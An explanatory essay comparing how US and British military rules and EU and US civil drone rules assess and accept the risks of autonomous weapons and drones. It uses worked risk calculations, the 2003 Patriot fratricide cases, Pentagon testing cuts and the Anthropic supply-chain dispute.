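The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, writes the rules for its own weapons, tests them, approves them and fights with them. California, by contrast, could order Waymo off its freeways because the state and the company are separate. The department also faces enemies who look for ways to make its weapons fail. Doing nothing is seldom safe either, because an air-defence missile that stays in its launcher leaves people exposed to attack.

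The department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive specifies who has to approve an autonomous weapon and what they must check first. Breaking Defense reported when the revision came out that the directive doesn't ban any particular weapon.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that the operator, the person at the controls, has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class. A missile that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model therefore counts as autonomous.

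Every new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means making it available for real operations. The same applies to an existing weapon that gains autonomy. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

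- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that protect a crewed vehicle or a base with people in it from sudden or massed attacks, by shooting at equipment such as incoming missiles
- supervised weapons that shoot at equipment to protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

An exempt weapon still goes through the ordinary procurement process, and its developers should record why they think it is exempt. The exemption for defending bases and vehicles is understandable, since a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, but supervisors of these weapons also have the least time to correct a mistake.

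### Plans first, then proof

The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. They have to verify the following:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
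|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it over the use of force | Demonstrations with the real controls, training and doctrine confirm this |
| Limits | The weapon is designed to stay within the intended time and area, and to break off or ask a person if it can't | No separate check |
| Bystanders | The design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets | No separate check |
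| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | The safety and security measures are in place, and somebody is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon's reliability and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Users | No separate check | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
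| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Weapons that use AI must also follow the department's ethical principles, which include being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

After the first operational tests, engineers have to check that later changes haven't damaged critical safety features. The directive treats a weapon as a machine that moves between operating states, such as searching, tracking and firing. A new state needs its own tests, and if a change affects how the weapon moves between states, the whole weapon may need another operational test. Suppose an update lets a drone keep searching for targets after it loses radio contact. The search software may be unchanged, but the drone can now use it when nobody can intervene. Waymo's school-bus fault arose in a similar way.

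When the military need is urgent, any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, but the directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

### Acceptable to whom

The directive makes the research and engineering chief responsible for priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, but it does not specify any thresholds itself. Testing must be adequate given the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or weapon users did not mean to target.

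The directive defines failure much more broadly than aviation does, including human error, jamming, decoys and cyberattacks. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean never engaging a target. That is reasonable, but it makes the acceptable risk depend on how much the commander wants the target destroyed. Without published thresholds, nobody outside the department can tell whether officials have applied the same standard to two weapons, or relaxed it for one they needed badly.

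The rule of three assumes that failures happen at a constant rate, but an enemy can change the rate. This is a good argument against relying on a single fixed failure rate. Suppose a weapon mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in one of 10,000 test images because of an unusual pattern of shadows on the roof. On a civilian road, such a mistake would stay rare. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every bus in a city, and the weapon's test score would then no longer predict how often it fails.

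A threshold could still specify which countermeasures the weapon must withstand. It would be even more useful for mistakes that can happen without enemy action, such as firing at a friendly aircraft on its normal route home.

### The risk matrix

For system safety, the directive refers to MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard from 2012 that covers systems from trucks to missiles. Engineers list the hazards and rate each one by severity and probability. A catastrophic mishap causes death or permanent total disability, or costs at least $10 million. A critical one causes permanent partial disability or puts at least three people in hospital. A marginal one keeps somebody off work for at least a day, and anything less severe is negligible.

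The standard describes the probabilities in words and gives example numbers in an appendix, which a programme can replace with its own. With the example numbers, the matrix looks like this:

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
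| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The result determines who may accept the risk. The programme manager can accept a medium or low risk. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, decides whether to accept a serious risk, and the service's top acquisition official decides whether to accept a high one. A representative of the future users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

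Consider an imaginary automatic gun that protects an air base from drones. The hazard is that it fires at a friendly helicopter, which would be catastrophic. The example assumes that every wrong shot kills somebody:

1. Over its life, the gun tracks friendly helicopters 5,000 times and mistakes one in 10,000 for a drone, which gives 0.5 expected mistakes.
2. The supervisor has a few seconds to stop it and succeeds half the time, so 0.25 wrong shots remain. This is "frequent", and the risk is high.
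3. Engineers add a separate receiver that recognises friendly transponders and blocks 99% of the wrong shots. The expected number falls to 0.0025. This is "occasional", and the risk is still high.
4. The base locks the gun during scheduled flights, which removes 90% of the encounters. The expected number falls to 0.00025, or one in 4,000. This is "remote", and the risk is serious.

A program executive officer can now accept the risk. To lower it to medium, the engineers would need to make a wrong shot another 250 times less likely. The "remote" class is so wide that making a wrong shot 100 times less likely would not change the rating. The rating also applies to only one gun. If the military buys 200, the chance that at least one of them shoots at a helicopter is about 5%.

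As in civil aviation, software gets no failure rate. The standard sorts it into five control categories:

- **Autonomous:** the software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can intervene in time to prevent a mishap.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls the hardware, but there is time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or a person must act at once on what the software displays.
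- **Redundant fault-tolerant:** somebody or something else has to complete the command, and independent safeguards cover each hazard.
- **Influential:** the software only provides information that people may use in a decision.
- **No safety impact.**

The category and the severity together determine how thoroughly engineers must check the software. The gun's software is in one of the top two categories, depending on whether the safeguards have time to work. Because the mishap is catastrophic, both categories require the strictest checks: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests. If the developer omits any of this work, the software counts as a high risk.

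If the supervisor had to approve every shot and the other safeguards were in place, the gun's software could move to the third category, and the developer could skip the safety analysis of the code. This change would rely on the supervisor to reject wrong shots, even though no one has yet measured how often supervisors approve them. If supervisors accept nearly every shot the gun proposes, the software should stay in the stricter category.

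The biggest difference from civil aviation, which bans single failures that would be catastrophic, is that the US military's risk matrix doesn't forbid any level of risk. A sufficiently senior official can accept even a frequent, catastrophic risk. A war may require that, but it means the standard mainly determines who can accept a risk and does much less to limit which risks they can accept.

### What Patriot's tests had missed

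The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can detect, classify and engage targets with little human help. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both men aboard. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed the missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft.

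The British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on weapons from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. Their battery was waiting for communications equipment, so they had incomplete information about nearby air traffic. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The board recommended a cockpit warning for transponder failures and research into how such transponders fail.

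In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the task force considered its missile defence a success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which a largely automatic system makes sense, but in Iraq it mostly monitored friendly aircraft.

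Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. An identification system that is right about 99.995% of friendly flights looks superb on a test report. Yet of the 11 targets in these engagements, two were friendly, or 18%. A test with 300 friendly flights would have had only about a 1.5% chance of revealing an error that rare. To show that the error was even rarer, testers would have needed more than 61,000 flights without a mistake. (Many flights never came near a Patriot battery, so the true error rate per encounter was higher.)

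Scarce test flights are only part of the explanation, because some of the problems were already known. The task force said the identification equipment's poor performance was no surprise, since it had already shown up in exercises. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied Patriot crews, reported that operational tests had also revealed misclassified tracks, but that neither software upgrades nor crew training had dealt with them adequately. The task force recommended better identification, a shared picture of the airspace, and more control for the crews, supported by new software, displays and training.

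A human-supervised weapon like Patriot would probably still be exempt from senior review today when defending a base against missiles. The exemption is based on the crew's intended target, but the danger in 2003 came from the presence of other aircraft. A better rule would exempt such weapons only after tests in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

### Fewer testers, faster approvals

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an independent Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of the programmes it oversees and directs retesting after changes.

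In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink. The Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the deployment of weapons. The order cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The office had 94 people at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), and was authorised to employ 126 civilians.

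The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in June 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises its findings. The number of programmes under the office's oversight had stayed between 237 and 266 for several years, then fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some programmes had finished testing or ended. The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects in a fast-track procurement scheme. Its remaining staff were responsible for more weapons, often outside their expertise. The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it didn't identify any that had.

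The public can also see less of the office's remaining work. In August, Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that the office had removed its annual reports from public view. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from them. This is a real danger, since a report on the conditions that cause a weapon to make errors could help an adversary create those conditions. But the Office of Senator Warren (2026) points out that the law requires an unclassified version for this situation.

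On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer unnecessary barriers, but also for reliable, controllable systems and rigorous testing. No new version of the directive appears to have become public by early December, although the Pentagon could have completed one without announcing it.

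The Pentagon revised its instructions for choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. The chapter says that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems, but warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true of current systems even though the chapter shows where planners expect the human role to shrink in future ones.

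On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer-term paperwork continues. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and lawyers should normally finish their reviews within ten days. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version from 5 November tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

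A US Department of War memo speeds up approvals for counter-drone weapons. It doesn't change the rules on when troops may use them or permit compromises on public safety, according to the department's announcement, published in the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memo matters for autonomy because a supervised gun that protects a base from drones can be exempt from senior review, and the faster approvals may then be the main check on it.

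### What a delay costs

Hegseth summed up the case for speed in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait for a perfect weapon have to fight with an old one or none. Kalra and Groves made a similar argument for releasing automated cars early, but the argument is stronger in war because the enemy is also improving.

If jamming prevents a person from controlling a drone, an army may have to choose between letting the drone act autonomously and losing it. In a June 2026 report recounted in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a Ukrainian developer said that ten AI-controlled drones had lost their communications link and then found and attacked targets by themselves, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. The same article describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in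 Zaporizhzhia in July. It carried a computer chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian commanders concluded that nobody had been controlling it.

Whether a delay for testing is worth it depends on how many lives the system would save in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drones kill one soldier at a base every two months and the automatic gun would prevent 80% of those deaths. Delaying the gun for a three-month test would lead to 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 more deaths on average. If the test has a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that would otherwise bring down a helicopter with ten people on board, it saves two lives on average, so the base should wait. If drones kill a soldier every two weeks, the same delay would lead to about five more deaths, and the base should get the gun immediately.

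Officials are therefore right to count delay as a risk, but they have to assess it as carefully as the risk of the weapon. Conditions at many American bases are very different from the second situation. Vincent reports that drone flights over them have raised fears of surveillance, and there may be airliners nearby. The memo also requires an official who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to a task force. That extra work will tempt officials to approve doubtful requests.

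Critics worry most about friendly fire and civilian deaths. Senator Gallego (2026) adds a strategic objection in a letter to Hegseth about the rewrite of the directive. An accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to restrict American bases or flights on its territory, which gives enemies a reason to cause an accident by tricking a hastily fielded weapon, as with the painted buses in the earlier example. Testing against such tricks takes time because testers have to work out how an enemy might deceive the weapon.

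Homeland Security News Wire argues that approval of a weapon that keeps learning in service may lose its value once the weapon meets conditions that its tests didn't include, especially if an enemy is feeding it misleading data. The rules for retesting assume that engineers make any changes to a weapon and know when they have made them.

Interim approvals could work much like the staged release of a robotaxi, starting with a few weapons at a few bases. That requires somebody to watch how they perform and withdraw permission if necessary, which may not happen. The GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some still at an early stage, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach the Pentagon's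 guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts.

Faster approval and fewer testers are a bad combination. A military can reasonably accept less evidence before release if it collects more afterwards, but the Pentagon has reduced its independent capacity to collect evidence at either stage.

Congress may reverse some of this. In June, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law, require ways for a person to intervene, and create a record of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* (Defense Daily) reports that work on a compromise between the bills was still under way. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare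 Command to unite its scattered drone programmes and wants it to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### When a supplier refuses

A supplier can also set its own threshold for readiness, as Paccar did for Aurora's trucks. Aurora accepted Paccar's threshold, but a similar disagreement between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court.

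In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the military accept "any lawful use", Liang reports. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and banned contractors from using them in defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives this account.

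The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on software whose maker may block a use the military considers lawful and necessary. A commander might discover the restriction in the middle of an operation. The government, unlike a company, also answers to voters and courts for how it uses force. The June memorandum made this position a general policy, and requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops rely on.

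Anthropic argues that the government violated its right to free speech by retaliating against it for its views, and misused a national security law instead of cancelling the contract in the normal way. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Seventeen former national security officials supported its request for a rehearing. They said Hegseth had announced the decision before the required review, and warned that the precedent would discourage developers from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump took the Pentagon's side.

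Two courts reached different results on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk because the Pentagon had used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the law that covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On this reading, training restrictions into Claude could count as manipulating the product. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's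 honest enforcement of restrictions as this kind of risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The ban on Claude in defence work therefore remains in force. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

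The rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, not how reliable a model must be before it may choose targets. In civil transport, operators must stay within the manufacturer's limits, but the Pentagon wants to set the limits itself, within the law. It has its own reviews for doing so, and it knows the mission better than any supplier. But a developer may know more about how its model fails, so reviewers should ask for that evidence, whoever sets the limits.

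### How Britain assigns the risk

British armed forces rely more on safety cases than on a matrix, and Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to provide them. JSP 936, a directive from 2024, covers AI throughout defence, including software that isn't used in weapons. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need approval from more senior people. Like Directive 3000.09, it doesn't specify a maximum rate of unintended engagements.

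Britain also chooses different people to accept the risk. After the Nimrod review, the armed forces introduced duty holders, senior officers who are personally responsible for the risk to life in the activities they command. In the American system, an official responsible for delivering the weapon accepts a serious risk, and the users' representative has to agree. That official is under pressure to keep the programme on schedule. A British duty holder commands the people who could die and can stop the activity. The British arrangement is better for peacetime flying and training, but an officer who badly needs a weapon in combat may be no more cautious than the official who buys it.

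The duty holder must also show that the risk is tolerable and meets the ALARP rule, as on Britain's railways. MIL-STD-882E similarly calls for engineers to reduce risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, but its matrix lets an official accept the remaining risk without comparing the price of the next safeguard with the lives it would save. For the automatic gun, with its one-in-4,000 chance of shooting at a helicopter, a British duty holder would have to ask whether a second transponder receiver was worth buying. A £500 receiver that removed 90% of the remaining risk to a helicopter with ten people on board would save 0.00225 lives per gun. That is worth about £3,600 at the old railway value of £1.6 million per life, so the gun should not enter service without the second receiver.

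## Civil and military drones compared

Companies and armed forces both fly uncrewed aircraft, or drones, sometimes over the same towns. Drones are therefore a good test of whether armed forces accept more risk than civilian operators. A remote pilot may steer a drone by hand or only supervise it, but if it fails, there is no pilot on board to steer it towards an empty field.

### The risk to people on the ground

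EU law sorts civil drone flights into three categories. A hobbyist with a small drone usually flies in the "open" category, without asking permission. Drones that carry passengers belong in the "certified" category, under rules much like those for crewed aircraft. Many commercial flights fall between the two, in the "specific" category, where operators usually have to assess the risk before the national aviation authority will authorise the flights.

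An international group of aviation authorities wrote the standard method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the current EU version. The target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. EASA chose it so that drones would be no more dangerous to these people than crewed aircraft, a level of risk that society seems to accept.

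The expected number of deaths depends on how often the drone crashes, how large an area each crash makes lethal, and how many people are in that area. Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 hours and kills anyone within 10 square metres, which is 10⁻⁵ square kilometres. Over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, the risk is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 1,000 = 10⁻⁶ deaths per flight hour

or one death per million hours, right at the target. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, the same drone could crash a hundred times as often, once every 100 hours, for the same risk.

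EASA has turned this calculation into a table, so that operators only need to look up a ground-risk class. Each class is roughly ten times as risky as the one below it:

| People per km² | Drone up to 1 m across | Up to 3 m | Up to 8 m | Up to 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uninvolved | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
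| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Each column also has a maximum speed. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) give the lethal area on which each column is based: 6.5 square metres for drones up to 1 metre across, 65 for those up to 3 metres, and 6,500 for those up to 20 metres. The drone in the example has a lethal area of 10 square metres, so it belongs in the 3-metre column. It is in class 6 over the suburb and class 4 over the farmland.

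An operator can lower the class by reducing the harm from a crash. Flying where most people are under a roof that the drone can't break through lowers it by one or two, as does avoiding places at their busiest times or fitting a parachute. Watching the ground during the flight and steering away from people lowers it by one. If the class is still above 7, the flight falls under the certified category.

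Such measures can fail too. In 2019, a Swiss Post delivery drone crashed near a group of young children in Zurich after its parachute opened but the line broke.

### How much evidence an operator needs

The operator also has to consider crewed aircraft. SORA allows one collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly avoid each other by sight, and one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. It divides airspace into four risk classes, from *a*, where crewed aircraft rarely fly, to *d*, where they are common.

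The ground and air classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level, or SAIL, which runs from I to VI:

| Airspace | Final ground-risk class 1–2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 | Class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air class *a* | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| Air class *b* | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| Air class *c* | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| Air class *d* | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

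At levels I to III, the national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the requirements. At level IV, EASA has to verify the design. Levels V and VI require a type certificate, as for a crewed aircraft.

The drone in the example would need level V to fly over the suburb in quiet airspace. If the operator gets one class of credit for roofs and one for a parachute, the level drops to III, and a statement from the designer may be enough. These two measures greatly reduce scrutiny but do nothing to stop the drone from crashing, so an authority should check them at least as carefully as the drone. EASA requires this only in part. It verifies a parachute if the operator claims two classes of credit for it, but for one class the operator can usually just submit evidence.

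A designer can also meet some of the requirements by test flying. EASA asks for 30 hours without a loss of control at level I, 300 at level II and 3,000 at level III. By the rule of three, these show with 95% confidence that the drone loses control no more than once in 10, 100 and 1,000 hours, respectively. If the pattern continued, level IV would need 30,000 hours, which would take one drone about ten years at eight hours a day. EASA doesn't consider such testing feasible at level IV or above.

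Operators can extend their permission in stages, much as robotaxi companies do. In EASA's example, an operator starts at level II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After flying 3,000 hours without losing control, it could move to areas with up to 5,000, provided it first shows that the denser area brings no new hazards or that it has dealt with them.

SORA's main weakness is that it limits risk per flight hour but not total risk. If delivery drones flew ten million hours a year over one city, and each operator just met the target, the city could expect ten deaths a year. An authority that approves one operator at a time could easily miss this.

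### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

Most of the commercial value of drones comes from flights beyond the pilot's sight. In the EU, an operator can declare that it will follow a standard scenario, use a risk assessment that EASA has already worked out for a common type of flight, or complete a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). On flights beyond the pilot's sight, the drone needs a way to detect and avoid crewed aircraft unless it flies in air risk class *a* or observers on the ground watch the sky. EASA assumes that an observer can't detect traffic more than about 3.7 kilometres away.

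Britain has its own version of SORA. According to the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the regulator can certify a drone's technical features once, and operators can rely on that certificate in their applications.

The United States still depends on waivers and exemptions for particular operators. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* counts only seven drone companies with the air-carrier certificate used for deliveries. Part 108, a rule proposed in August 2025, would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The deadline for the final rule is 7 December 2026. On 3 December it was still under White House review, which began in July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

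The most disputed part of the proposal is its right-of-way rule. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that drones would have priority over crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position, is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or is in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter would have to avoid a drone that may be too small to see in time. This shifts risk from the company that profits from the drone's flight to a pilot who does not profit from it. A better rule would make drones avoid every aircraft they can detect, and require aircraft to carry transmitters where drones can't detect them otherwise.

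Drone companies mostly complain about the wait for rules. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, Keller Cliffton, chief executive of the delivery company Zipline, warns that uncertainty about the rules drives away investors. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, replies that officials took longer because they didn't want to lock the industry into one technology. Most civil delays cost money, but some also lead to deaths because drones carry blood and medicines.

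### What military standards require

SORA excludes weapons, so an operator can't use it to approve an armed drone. NATO has its own airworthiness standards, including *STANAG 4671*, which covers fixed-wing military drones of 150 to 20,000 kg that regularly share airspace with other traffic. Its limit for a catastrophic failure condition is usually given as one per million flight hours. That is 1,000 times the limit for an airliner, but about the same as the limit for a small single-engined civil aeroplane.

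In this standard, a failure is catastrophic if it could cause an uncontrolled crash that kills someone. If the crew can still put the drone down on empty ground, the failure is classed as less severe, even if the aircraft is destroyed. An air force can therefore lose many drones without exceeding the limit.

Some military equipment makes a drone less safe to fly. Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, notes that the third edition of NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019) requires operating restrictions to compensate for any loss of safety. The standard recommends considering cybersecurity but leaves it out of scope, which is a serious gap for an aircraft whose enemies will try to take over its radio link.

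NATO's *Draft STANAG 4738* would let authorities relax some requirements for light vertical take-off drones that would hit the ground with less than 66 joules of energy. A one-kilogram drone reaches that energy after falling about seven metres.

*MIL-UAS-SPECIFIC* (Ducci, Senatore and colleagues, 2022) presents a military risk assessment, developed for the European Defence Agency, that also covers explosive payloads. SORA has a fixed target, but users of the military method first set an acceptable probability of killing someone. Governments can adjust other parameters too. This flexibility is useful in war, but one country can approve a flight that another, using the same method, rejects.

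### How often Predators and Reapers crashed

The best-known record of military drone losses comes from a 2014 Washington Post investigation. In its first dozen years, the US Air Force's Predator had 13.7 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours. From 2009, the rate fell to 4.8. The larger Reaper had 3.2, compared with about two for the F-16 fighter. These figures cover accidents that killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed the aircraft or did at least $2 million of damage.

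The newspaper found more than 400 major crashes of large US military drones since 2001, but no deaths from them. Many of the drones came down in thinly populated places, and some narrowly missed people.

EASA's table shows how much the location matters. The Predator's wingspan is about 17 metres, so its lethal area would be 6,500 square metres. At its later accident rate, it would meet SORA's target only over places with up to

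10⁻⁶ ÷ (4.8 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0065) ≈ 3 people per square kilometre

Over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, a Predator's risk would be about 300 times the target. This calculation overstates the risk, because some of the accidents happened on runways and EASA's estimates of the lethal area of a crash are deliberately large. But no civil authority would let a Predator patrol a suburb even if the true risk were a tenth of this, which would still be about 30 times the target.

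### Drones that armies expect to lose

A crash rate per flight hour means little for an attack drone designed to explode on its first mission. Its buyers care about the cost of each hit. Suppose a $500 drone reaches its target one time in four, and a $1,500 drone half the time. Each hit costs $2,000 with the first and $3,000 with the second, so an army may sensibly choose the cheaper drone even though it fails more often. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. In July 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft.

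A drone's warhead has to be far more reliable than the drone itself, because the soldiers who carry it to the front depend on it not going off early. The US standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a fuze's safety system fails and lets it arm or fire before its arming sequence starts.

The US Air Force's new Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, are much harder to classify. The first prototypes flew in 2025. Officials have aimed for a price of about $30 million or less, which is too much to treat the drones as ammunition but far less than a crewed fighter costs.

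How reliable military drones should be depends on whether there is a war. Suppose an air force has 100 drones that each fly 200 hours a year in training, and one crashes every 10,000 flight hours. The air force loses two a year, worth $60 million in total. Backup flight controls that cost $1 million per drone and halve the losses would pay for themselves in a little over three years. In a war where the enemy shoots each drone down after an average of 50 flight hours, only about one in 200 would crash because of a technical fault before being shot down. The backup controls would then hardly justify their added weight, unless the drones flew over friendly towns.

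A US military drone that selects its own targets is also subject to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Reviews under the directive address a different question from airworthiness, since a drone that rarely crashes may still mistake a bus for a tank.

### The suburban calculation in combat

Suppose a drone flying over a suburb crashes once in 10,000 hours and kills one person per million hours. An army then flies the same drone over a similar town in a war, where enemy jamming makes it crash once in ten hours. The risk to people below rises a thousandfold, to one death per thousand hours.

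If the drone carries a warhead that explodes in a crash and kills people within 10 metres, its lethal area grows from 10 square metres to 314. That increases the number of deaths by a further factor of 31. The population map may also be wrong, because people flee from some districts and crowd into others.

The calculation also assumes that the drone hits people at random, whereas an armed drone flies towards the people it has identified as targets. If it attacks once every ten flight hours, and one attack in 1,000 kills a civilian by mistake, it causes one such death per 10,000 hours, a hundred times the original crash risk. Better target identification might prevent some of these deaths, but a more reliable motor wouldn't.

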